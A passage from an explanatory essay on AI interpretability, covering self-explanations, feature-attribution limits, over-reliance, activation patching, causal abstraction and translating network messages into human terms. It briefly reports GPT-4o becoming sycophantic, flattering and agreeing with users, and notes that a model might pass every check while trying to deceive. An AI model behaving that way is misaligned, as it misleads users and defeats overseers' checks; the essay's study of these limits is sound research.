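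The two sets of results are compatible. A patient's record lists a dozen or so features, and a useful explanation need only indicate which of them mattered and in which direction. In a long conversation, any phrase may be the cause. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour because it was unexpected, so the first reasons that come to mind are less likely to be right. Self-explanations seem to help with ordinary choices among a few listed features, but the evidence suggests they don't help with surprising behaviour, which is where users most need an explanation.

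Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they trained two models to predict, yes or no, whether an edit would change their behaviour. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation, though Opus is much stronger than the smaller of the two. But a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, which counts against the idea that models draw on private knowledge of themselves, at least for this task.

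### Scores for the parts of an input

Many explanations consist of numbers instead of words. A feature-attribution method scores each feature of an input, such as a pixel or a patient's age, for its contribution to the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which Kim co-wrote, proved that with a popular family of these methods, one can't safely infer from a positive score for blue that the classifier would rate a bluer slide as more cancerous.

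The methods in this family share two properties. They are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for some reference inputs, called the baseline:

Σ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the baseline,

where φⱼ is the score of feature *j*. They are also linear in a particular sense: if a model merely adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

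Suppose two classifiers look only at how blue a slide is. Both give one slide a 0.7 probability of cancer and a colourless baseline slide a probability of 0.4. Completeness then fixes the score for blueness at 0.3 in both cases. The scores would be the same even if making the slide slightly bluer raised the first classifier's output and lowered the second's.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user wants to decide, from the scores alone, between two hypotheses about what the model does when one feature varies within some range, for instance that the output stays the same or that it rises. Let specificity be the probability that she accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the probability that she rejects it when the second is true, each taken for the model that makes her task hardest. Then, for any complete and linear method and any way of using its scores,

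specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. Second, the class of models is rich enough to include ones that behave as either hypothesis requires within that range and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but get the same score, because their behaviour far away, where the baseline is, offsets the difference.

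To test whether the worst case is typical, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. On images, so did every other method they tried. This casts doubt on Sullivan's view that maps of the important regions of an image usually reveal enough about a model. However, the image experiments varied single pixels, so they are weaker evidence about maps that highlight a whole region, such as a patch of snow behind a wolf.

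The theorem does not cover every case. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour correctly. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature moves very slightly, is reliable for small enough changes. LIME also looks only at the model's behaviour near the input, and it sometimes beat guessing by a wide margin on tabular data, which fits what Hase and Bansal found with students.

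The most reliable way around this limit is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose that the output never changes faster than the feature does, and that the user wants to know whether a 5% change in the feature can move the output by more than 1%. Five runs at random settings would detect such an effect with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, and never raise a false alarm, according to a formula from Bilodeau and colleagues. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features varied together, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs.

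### Over-reliance

The doctor could predict perfectly what the classifier would do with a bluer slide and still not know whether to accept its label for this one. To help her decide, an explanation should make her more willing to accept correct labels without making her equally willing to accept wrong ones.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier labels 90 of 100 slides correctly. Without explanations, the doctor accepts 85 of the correct labels and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. She overrules the other 6 wrong labels, so she diagnoses 91 patients correctly. With persuasive explanations, she accepts 89 correct labels and 8 wrong ones. She is still right for 91 patients, but she now catches only 2 of the classifier's 10 mistakes instead of 6. Researchers call this acceptance of wrong labels over-reliance, and it can't be detected from overall accuracy alone.

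*Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023), a review of studies of people making decisions with AI, notes that people who do not know how uncertain a model's predictions are may rely on them too much or too little. Explanations could make this worse by raising confidence without raising accuracy. In Hong and Roth's study, participants' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose by two percentage points. Some abandoned a correct prediction after reading an explanation. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, although this plausible detail did not determine the answer.

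The evidence from this study is indirect, because Hong and Roth measured confidence in predictions about GPT-4, not willingness to accept its answers. They also found an effect in the other direction. Model judges that saw an explanation were less inclined to assume that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer, especially when that answer was wrong. In those cases the drop reached 30 points on some sets of questions. A reader who checks the reasons can find an error, but a busy doctor may not check them.

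Kim is wary of trust as a goal for this reason. She told Quanta Magazine that people are gullible and easily persuaded to trust something, so interpretability should aim to reveal when a system is unsafe to use. She doesn't think this requires complete understanding. She would happily cut down a tree with a chainsaw whose workings she doesn't know, if the manual listed the dangers.

### Track record, questioning and rare failures

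Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, put more weight on experience with a system. In an article for Warwick Business School, they point out that people manage to work together without being able to inspect each other's neurons. We ask each other for reasons, pose hypothetical cases, and notice when someone contradicts an earlier answer. They go further than Lipton in claiming that people often confabulate, giving fluent but false accounts of how they decided. This does limited damage because we test those accounts. Chater and Myers propose to test AI systems in the same way, both before release and for as long as we use them.

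A classifier's track record seems to be a good guide to common errors. If it has agreed with later biopsies on thousands of similar slides, that is better evidence for its next label than any explanation yet tested. Rare errors are harder to catch this way. Suppose that a classifier fails at random on one slide in 10,000. A trial of 1,000 slides has a 90% chance of including no failures, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. The trial would need about 30,000 slides to have a 95% chance of including even one, yet a laboratory that reads 100,000 slides a year would meet about ten. A larger trial would still miss failures that occur only under conditions absent from it, such as conditions at a new laboratory.

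Questioning a model can work better than waiting for failures to appear, because the questioner can target a suspected weakness. Karvonen and colleagues in effect automated this questioning with a system that ran 5 to 15 experiments on each odd behaviour, at a cost of one or two dollars. It found causes that the models' own explanations had not helped anyone predict. But it could investigate only behaviour it had already detected, and it examined 30 responses to each prompt. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear in a set of 30 about 0.3% of the time.

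Chater and Myers concede that a system may pass every check and still be unreliable, or may be trying to deceive, and that internal analysis matters for safety. They also concede that people trust each other partly because they share a cognitive architecture, an evolutionary history and a bodily life. This matters more than they allow. We know roughly when a doctor is likely to fail, for instance when she is tired or has never seen the disease before, so we know what to ask her. A classifier might rely on a tint that every doctor disregards, and nobody might think to ask about it. A hundred hospitals using the same classifier would also all share its weakness, whereas a hundred doctors are unlikely to have the same one.

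Kim's approach has an advantage here, because looking inside the model might reveal that it depends on the tint before the tint has harmed anyone. The tool wouldn't have to be very reliable, because a false lead can be checked in few runs. On the assumptions of Bilodeau and colleagues, checking one named feature takes five runs, while searching ten at once takes thousands. But a tool that finds nothing gives much less reassurance. Karvonen and colleagues found that, in cases where an edit did change the behaviour, one verbalizer stated a causal link only 0.6% of the time.

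## What makes a causal story about a network true?

An engineer who examines the classifier's activations might find some that track the bluish tint. This would give her a lead but not yet a causal story, because a network can carry information that its later layers don't use.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes from Jacqueline Harding three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. First, the pattern has to carry information about the property that a simple classifier could read off. Second, the network has to use this information, so that removing it makes the network do worse at its task. Third, it has to be possible to make the network misrepresent the property. For example, copying the pattern from a bluish slide into a run on a colourless one should make the network more likely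 to treat the colourless slide as bluish. Observation can establish only that the information is there, so finding out whether the network uses it requires changing the activations and watching the output.

### Copying a state from one run into another

Activation patching does this with two inputs that differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. Suppose the engineer makes a copy of the doctor's slide and removes the tint from the copy. She then takes the following steps.

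1. She runs the classifier on the original slide, saves all the activations, and notes the output, a 0.9 probability of cancer. This is the clean run ("clean" only means that nobody has altered the input).
2. She runs the classifier on the slide without the tint, and the output falls to 0.3. This is the altered run.
3. She repeats the altered run, but overwrites one group of activations in the twelfth layer with the values she saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.
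4. She notes the new output and works out how much of the difference it restores:

recovery = (patched output − altered output) / (clean output − altered output).

If the patched output is 0.75, the recovery is (0.75 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 75%. If patching another group of activations in the same layer raises the output only to 0.33, the recovery is 5%. The engineer can repeat this procedure across the network to map the route by which the tint affects the label.

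A high recovery shows that a state is enough to carry the influence, given everything else in that run, but not that the network needs the state. An engineer can test whether it does by deleting the state from the clean run, which researchers call ablation. The two tests can disagree. If two groups of activations both record the tint, and the later layers respond when either one does, then copying either group into the altered run restores the output, but deleting either one from the clean run leaves the output unchanged. An engineer who only deleted groups one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

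In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) applied patching to GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million weights. Test sentences followed the pattern "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Anna". The model scored the right name above the wrong one every time, by 3.73 points on average. Munigety copied states at each of 12 layers and 15 word positions, using 30 pairs of sentences that differed only in the names. The position of the correct name mattered throughout the network. By layers 10 and 11 the last word mattered too, since the model makes its prediction at that position.

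Munigety then patched the model's attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another. One head in layer 9 had a recovery of 1.02, slightly more than the whole difference. This is possible because other heads push the output the other way. Copying the state of one head in layer 10 moved the output away from the right name, giving a strongly negative recovery. Other researchers had already found these heads in 2022, so the result is a successful check of the method.

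Patching can also mislead, because it can put a network into a state it never reaches on its own. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about this. Critics warned that an intervention may activate a "dormant" pathway that plays no part in ordinary runs. The output then changes as the explanation predicts, even though the explanation misdescribes how the network normally works. Defenders replied that such an explanation still allows people to predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to steer the classifier, but it doesn't answer the doctor, who asked how the classifier arrived at this label.

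### Matching an algorithm to a network

The story that Haiku adds by two parallel paths involves several states and a way of combining them, so it needs a test of the whole arrangement. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined one standard, causal abstraction, in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues have since developed it for neural networks. Under this standard, an algorithm is a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones. It explains a network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network's activations so that swapping a variable's value always has the same effect on the output as swapping the matching activations.

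In symbols, let *A*(*b*; *V* ← *s*) be the algorithm's output on input *b* when its variable *V* takes the value it would have had on another input, *s*. Let *N*(*b*; *H* ← *s*) be the network's output on *b* when the matching activations *H* take the values they would have had on *s*. The standard requires that

*N*(*b*; *H* ← *s*) = *A*(*b*; *V* ← *s*)

for every choice of *b* and *s*, and likewise when one swaps several variables at once.

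Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, test this on a task we can picture with four coloured cards. The network should output yes if the first two cards and the last two both match or both differ, and no otherwise. One candidate algorithm has a variable for each pair, recording whether its cards match. For red, red, blue, green, only the first pair matches, so the output is no. For red, blue, green, green, only the second pair matches, so the output is again no. Now suppose we run the algorithm on the first set of cards but give the first pair's variable its value from the second set. Neither pair now counts as matching, so the output becomes yes. If the network also switches to yes when researchers swap in the corresponding activations from the second set, that is good evidence for the algorithm, since neither set of cards produces a yes by itself.

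Researchers measure the fit by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. If the outputs match after 190 of 200 swaps, the accuracy is 95%. If there are only two possible outputs, an unrelated algorithm would still score about 50%.

A variable rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so Geiger and colleagues search for it among combinations of activations. Their method rotates a layer's activations by multiplying them by a table of numbers, swaps some of the rotated values, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation so that as many swaps as possible have the effect the algorithm predicts. Researchers therefore don't need to know in advance where a variable is, but they find the mapping by looking for one that makes the algorithm fit.

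### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it seeks. A valid one has to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the network itself, not the software around it. A chatbot also includes a program that picks words using the network's probabilities, and it may include others that search the web or feed the network's written working back to it. Someone who explains an answer by reading that working is explaining this whole system rather than the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the restriction to networks has a drawback, since people deal with systems, and a system with many interacting parts may behave in ways that no study of a single network would reveal.

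An explanation is "ontic" if the things it mentions exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a pen that supposedly fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. The story has causes and effects in the right order, but there is no aether. Similarly, a story about the classifier's "tint detector" fails if no pattern of activations satisfies Harding's conditions for representing the tint.

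A causal-mechanistic explanation gives every step from cause to effect. "Metals expand when heated" is a law, and the mechanism behind it is that the atoms vibrate harder and move further apart. "Bluer slides get higher scores" might be an equally dependable rule about the classifier, and a doctor could find it useful, but it leaves out everything that happens between the slide and the score.

An explanation is falsifiable if some possible result would count against it. "The classifier combines many subtle cues" is compatible with any patching result. But "the tint affects the label through these activations in the twelfth layer" would be less credible if overwriting those activations didn't change the label.

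Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. The claim that Haiku carries the one could pass the first test and fail the second. But the second test assumes that the network contains a correct account to match, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the "ur-explanation". They argue that there is only one.

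### Forty-five thousand readings of one network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether an explanation of a network is unique, using networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons, and one output. It computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is deleted, and found 85. For each circuit, they tried to read every neuron as a simple logical operation, such as AND or OR, in a way consistent with its activations. There were about 536 ways to do this per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched their variables under swaps. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

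Two algorithms for XOR can imply quite different things about what happens inside a network. One might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another might check whether only the first input is 1, or only the second. If both inputs are 1, each algorithm outputs 0, but "at least one" and "both" are true in the first, while both conditions are false in the second.

Larger networks had even more possible explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for candidate algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four operations. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last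 few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These numbers probably overstate the problem. Imagine a neuron whose activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when one is, and 1 when both are. If the threshold between off and on is 0.25, the neuron computes OR, and if it is 0.75, the neuron computes AND. Méloux and colleagues would count these as two readings, but the activation tracks how many inputs are 1, and an account that allowed it three values would replace both. They also treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network might well run it in both. Still, even a much smaller number than 45,543 would be too many for anyone who expects the usual tests to leave only one explanation.

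### Letting the mapping do the work

Sutter and colleagues prove a more general result. Causal abstraction does not itself require the mapping between network and algorithm to be a rotation, or simple in any other way. If any reversible mapping will do, then every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it, provided that a few assumptions hold:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as is true of texts and digital images.
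- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the correct answers.

None of these conditions is very demanding. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, language models of the usual design almost certainly satisfy the second before training. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that real models can produce all their outputs.

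The proof works because no two inputs leave the same activations, so one can in principle recover the whole input from any layer. A complicated enough mapping can therefore convert the activations into the input, calculate the algorithm's variable, and, after a swap, convert the result into activations that make the network give the required answer. Such mappings would show that Haiku carries the one, at least for the sums it gets right, and also that it doesn't, since the two-path algorithm would fit equally well.

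A mapping that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like Munigety's. Their candidate algorithm checks whether the giver is named first or second, then outputs the other name. With an elaborate mapping, the algorithm perfectly fit models of every size before they were trained, when their weights were random and they could not do the task. After training, it still fit the two smallest models, though less well, and those models never learned the task. On the card task, an untrained network scored over 80%.

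The obvious remedy is to restrict the mapping. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations and similar linear mappings, the largest Pythia model they tested came close to a perfect score only after full training, and its score rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task, as a measure of what a network has learned should. But the restriction assumes that networks store variables along directions, and they apparently store some, such as the days of the week, in other ways. Even on the card task, the choice of mapping affected the conclusion. With linear mappings, the variables for the pairs seemed much harder to find in the third layer, but this difference disappeared with more flexible mappings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability cannot avoid such assumptions. If so, we can be no more confident in a causal story than in its assumption about storage, and researchers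 should state and test that assumption too.

Another reply is to prefer simpler accounts. This helps against absurdly complicated mappings, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much accuracy a simpler mapping is worth. Setting λ when trading fidelity against brevity raises the same difficulty. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one should dismiss a quite different explanation just because it involves one more neuron. In their experiments, simplicity did not identify a single best explanation.

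One can also require that a mapping work on new inputs. The theorem does not guarantee this, and Sutter and colleagues describe the mapping in their proof as an extreme case of overfitting, meaning that it is fitted so closely to known cases that it may not hold for others. But they scored their trained mappings on examples kept out of training, and the untrained models still passed. New examples of the same kind are therefore too easy a test. Unfamiliar names or a different sentence structure would make the test harder.

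Comparison with an untrained copy of the network seems the most useful safeguard. If a mapping fits the algorithm to random weights just as well, the good score is not evidence of what the network has learned. The comparison cannot decide between two algorithms that both fit only the trained network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that choosing may not always be necessary, since physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make the same predictions. The doctor could tolerate such disagreement if all the remaining accounts implied that removing the tint would change the label.

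### Must a true story be too long?

Even a unique causal story might be useless to people. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes the worry that faithful explanations grow with the complexity of a system until nobody can use them. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks networks may carry out computations that have no short or humanly comprehensible description. Nguyen also points out that other sciences can often assign a question to a level, such as the cell or the atom, and ignore what lies below. With a network, it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training data, or all of these.

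Potts replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this comparison by noting that researchers have complete access to a network. That access answers anyone who doubts that causal facts about networks can be discovered. It does less to address the worry about length, which is that there are already too many facts, because easy experiments produce more of them.

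Olah answers the worry more directly in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a 2022 essay. He compares a network's weights to a compiled program, the version that a computer runs, without the names and comments its programmers wrote. Someone who reverse-engineers such a program studies its code, which is finite, because listing what it does for every input would take forever. People often manage to understand operating systems this way, even though they are enormous. Olah warns against expecting a short explanation.

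The comparison between networks and programs has a weakness that Olah partly acknowledges. Programs keep separate things in separate places in memory, partly because programmers find this easier to think about. Nobody arranged a network's activations to be easy to read, and a network whose neurons respond to several unrelated things resembles a program with a very strange memory layout. Also, no single person understands the whole of a modern operating system, so engineers know their own parts and look up the rest. A complete causal story of a large model, if there is one, would probably also be something specialists consult rather than something a doctor could hold in her head.

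She may not need it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim of Dmitry Vaintrob's, that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. Someone who has to guarantee that the classifier never fails will need a long account, whereas the doctor wants to know whether the tint pushed one label over the threshold, and a single well-chosen patch might answer that. The objection from length is therefore strongest against guarantees. (Whether the individual steps would make sense to a person, even one at a time, is a separate conjecture.)

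### What tracing recovers, and what it misses

Potts is optimistic about the field but gives a sobering example of its practical record. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them. According to Potts, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody predicted the problem or helped fix it by studying the model's internal mechanisms.

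Tracing works best on narrow tasks, where it can find the main components that carry information to an output. It is much less reliable at finding components that matter only in combination. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each head alone takes 144 patches per pair of sentences, and testing every pair of heads takes 10,296. Testing every combination would take about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers therefore mostly test components one at a time, and can miss backup components that take over when another is disabled.

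Munigety's later experiments show that even a successful trace can leave much of a model unexplained. Munigety used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features responded strongly to one name and barely to others, so they looked like the model's representations of those names. Deleting one lowered the model's preference for the corresponding name by 0.7 points. But when Munigety deleted fifteen of them together, the model still chose the right name in 98% of the sentences. The fifteen accounted for 31% of the variation in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the full set, so most of what the model represented at that point lay outside the features a person would have picked out.

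The features that responded most exclusively to one name also tended to have the weakest effect on the output. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the head in layer 9 still had a recovery of 0.96, but the features lost much of their effect, even where they responded as before. An engineer who tracked only when the features were active would have missed this loss. These results come from one independent researcher's work on one small, old model, and larger models may differ. But the results are a good reason not to treat a feature's label as proof of what it does.

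Munigety also notes that patching has the opposite shortcoming, since it can locate information without identifying it. The engineer can tell from a recovery of 1.02 where to look, but she still has to put into words what the head in layer 9 passes on.

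## What does it mean to explain a network by translation?

Patching shows an engineer which activations matter, but not always what they are about. Several researchers describe the missing step as translation. They look for words or examples that convey to a person what the activations convey to the rest of the network.

### A translator for humans

Kim and colleagues put this idea in mathematical form when they introduced their method for testing classifiers for concepts. They describe the state of a network as a point in a space *E*ₘ, whose axes are data such as pixel values and activations. People work in a different space, *E*ₕ, whose axes are concepts such as "striped" or "fused glands". An interpretation is then a function

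*g* : *E*ₘ → *E*ₕ.

For example, *g* might take a list of 128 activations and return two numbers, 0.8 for fused glands and 0.1 for a bluish tint. Kim and colleagues accept that *g* may leave some of the machine's state unexplained and will never cover every human concept.

Nobody has a list of the axes of *E*ₕ, so Kim and colleagues define each concept by a set of examples. For "curly", they suggest pictures of hairstyles and textures. Although the function *g* runs from the machine to the person, their search for it starts with a concept people have and looks for its counterpart in the network. This is human-to-machine translation. Machine-to-human translation starts from an internal state and produces words or examples. A doctor who works only from her own concepts will miss the tint if she never thinks to ask about it. Starting from the network's states could reveal the tint, but it could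 also produce many descriptions she has no use for.

Kim called her method a "translator for humans" in the 2019 interview with Quanta Magazine. She had in mind users who know their own field but not machine learning, and she counted a translation as successful if it let them use a system safely. One of them, a doctor who treated diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, had many hypotheses about what a model might be doing and was excited to test them. Kim said that such experts would rather name the concepts themselves than receive a list. She considered conversation between machines and humans the crux of interpretability.

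### Communication in both directions

A correct statement in a person's own language can still fail to inform her. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) compares current explanation methods to a car that shows a speed of 212,085 furlongs per fortnight and then does nothing when the driver brakes. That is about 127 kilometres an hour, but few drivers could work it out on the road. The paper recommends that the machine have access to whatever the human decision-maker considers relevant, and that each side be able to criticise the other's explanations and get a meaningful response. A doctor who knows her patient has had chemotherapy, for instance, should be able to tell the system and see whether its answer changes.

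If explanation is a kind of translation, whether a model is intelligible depends on who is using it. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) defines intelligibility as a property of the exchange between two agents, judged by the result of running a communication protocol. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on unifying explanation methods, notes that two people may interpret the same display differently.

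The person and the machine also need a shared vocabulary. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) argues that communication is possible when the names people give to their concepts can be transferred to the machine's concepts without changing what the names mean. The shared vocabulary has to include even words like "and". In an example from *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a user judges an object round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3, then multiplies these to get 0.27 for "small and round". Another common rule takes the lower of the two numbers, which would give 0.3, so a user and a machine could use "small" and "round" in the same way but still use "and" differently.

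Ayonrinde (2025) brings these demands together in *Position: Interpretability is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, arguing that a good explanation has to be faithful to the model, understandable to the person who receives it, and effectively communicated. Ayonrinde thinks that research on internal mechanisms has concentrated on faithfulness, and proposes also using the model's representations to teach people new concepts. Kim's work has moved in the same direction. The web page for ICML's workshop *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* (2026), where she spoke, describes her as extracting useful knowledge from AI systems and teaching it to people.

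The emphasis on communication is a useful correction, but an explanation must still be faithful to the model. A user could ask good questions about how Haiku carried the one, get clear answers, and still come away with a false belief about the model. A definition of successful translation therefore has to specify what must stay the same when a machine's state is translated into human language.

### Matching beliefs

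Andreas, Dragan and Klein gave the first formal answer in *Translating Neuralese* (2017). They trained pairs of networks to cooperate in games. In one game, each network drove a car across an intersection and had to avoid a collision. Neither network could observe the other's car, but at each step it could send the other network a list of 64 numbers. The training didn't specify what the numbers should mean. They might have represented a car's exact position, or only signalled when it entered and left the intersection.

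Translation software normally learns from texts that exist in two languages, but no such texts exist for these messages, which Andreas and colleagues call "neuralese". Pairing a machine's message with what a person says in the same situation is not enough, since the person might choose to communicate something else. Andreas and colleagues therefore count a phrase as a translation of a message if both give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

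Let *z* be a message, *x* the speaker's situation, and *c* what the listener can see for herself. By Bayes' rule, her beliefs after receiving the message are

β(*x*) = *p*(*x* | *z*, *c*) = *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*x* | *c*) / Σ *p*(*z* | *x*′) · *p*(*x*′ | *c*),

where the sum runs over all possible situations *x*′. Suppose that the other car is equally likely to be approaching the intersection, inside it or past it. It sends a certain message 35% of the time when approaching, 10% when inside and 5% when past. The message should then give the listener beliefs of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Suppose also that records of people playing the game show that phrase A, "nearly there", gives beliefs of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and phrase B, "I'm through", gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.7).

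Andreas and colleagues measure the difference between two sets of beliefs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D*(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(*x*) · ln[β(*x*) / β′(*x*)],

which is zero if they are identical and grows as they move apart. For the two phrases,

- A: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.03
- B: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 1.17

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Phrase A has the lower divergence, so it is the better translation. The listener may see different things on different occasions, so the full criterion averages the divergence over the contexts in which the message and the phrase are likely to occur:

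*q*(*z*, *z*′) = average of *D*(β ‖ β′),

where β comes from the machine's message *z* and β′ from the human phrase *z*′. The translation is the phrase with the lowest *q*.

This method can reject a phrase that people use all the time. If players say "OK" equally often wherever they are, hearing it doesn't change the listener's beliefs, which stay at one third for each situation. Its divergence from the message is about 0.30, ten times that of phrase A. A method that picked the phrase people most often say when a machine would send this message might still choose "OK".

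### Preserving beliefs or actions

Andreas and colleagues also considered defining a message's meaning by what it makes the listener do, and used an invented game to show why this can give a different translation. The speaker has one of three shapes in mind, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. One language has a word for each shape, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The few-sided shape and one many-sided shape, the hexagon, are large. The other many-sided shape is small.

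"Many" is a more accurate translation of "hexagon" than "few", but it leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull, while "few" leads her to the right lever by giving her a false belief about the shape. Andreas and colleagues chose translations that preserve beliefs because they wanted people to understand the systems as well as cooperate with them. In the same way, a doctor might make better decisions if an interface told her "the glands are separate" whenever the classifier was about to give a false alarm, but she would learn nothing true about the slide or the classifier.

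They also proved that preserving beliefs limits the harm to cooperation. In a simplified game with one message, one action and a reward between 0 and 1, a listener who chooses the best action given her beliefs loses on average at most √(2*q*) of the reward she would have earned with a shared language. For phrase A, *q* is about 0.027 if there is only one context, so the loss is at most about 0.23. For phrase B the limit is 1.53, which is no guarantee, since she cannot lose more than 1. In the hexagon game, "many" divides the listener's belief equally between two shapes, so its divergence from "hexagon" is ln 2, or 0.69, and the limit is 1.18, which is also too high to help.

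Milco, a blogger who disclaims expertise in interpretability, compares the problem with translation between natural languages and argues that a translation can succeed only in the respects one cares about. The two translations of "hexagon" are a clear case. (Whether there is any fact about which translation is correct is a further problem.)

### The first results

Andreas and colleagues tried their criterion on the driving game and on two games in which a speaker had to identify one of two colours or one of two photographs of birds. They compared it with choosing phrases at random and with a "direct" method modelled on ordinary machine translation. To avoid testing people on every message, they trained a simple model to interpret phrases as people do. The model agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on both birds and driving.

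Matching beliefs worked best for both colours and birds. With colours, the simulated listener did slightly better on translated machine messages than on people's descriptions, apparently because the networks had found a better way to distinguish colours and the translation preserved it.

The driving game was harder. Andreas and colleagues collected nearly 400 games between people, with over 2,000 messages. In the test, the listener received a translated message and had to say which of two situations the speaker had been in. The last column of the table shows the score when no translation was needed.

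| Direction | Random phrase | Direct method | Matching beliefs | Shared language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network to simulated person | 50% | 45% | 57% | 77% |
| Person to network | 50% | 45% | 61% | 85% |

Translation thus recovered between a quarter and a third of the advantage that a shared language gives over guessing. In the driving task, a network drove alongside a recording of a person's moves and received translations of the person's messages. It earned an average reward of 1.54, compared with 1.49 for the direct method and 1.93 for two networks that shared a language. It completed the task 67% of the time with either method of translation. These modest results, from small networks in simple games, show that the criterion can be applied, but they provide little evidence about whether it would work on a large model.

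The method also has limits that better results would not remove. Andreas and colleagues chose translations from a fixed stock of phrases, so the method always returns the best phrase available, however bad. If phrase A were missing, even "OK" would become an acceptable translation. A user would need to see the divergence as well as the phrase.

Matching beliefs about the speaker's situation also does not show how the speaker arrived at its message. Two networks with very different internals would get the same translations if they sent the same messages in the same situations. So a good translation gives a person concepts she can use, but not a causal explanation. Andreas and colleagues suggest extending the idea to the two halves of a single network, where one half encodes an input and the other decodes it. An engineer could treat the classifier's twelfth layer as a message to the thirteenth.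 She could then work out what an ideal listener could infer from that message, but she would still need patching to find out what the thirteenth layer does with it.

### Translating the terms and shortening the formula

Even a complete dictionary would not make the classifier easy to understand if its output depended on thousands of named properties. *What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates translation, which finds human terms for the quantities a model uses, from approximation, which finds a simpler function that behaves like the model.

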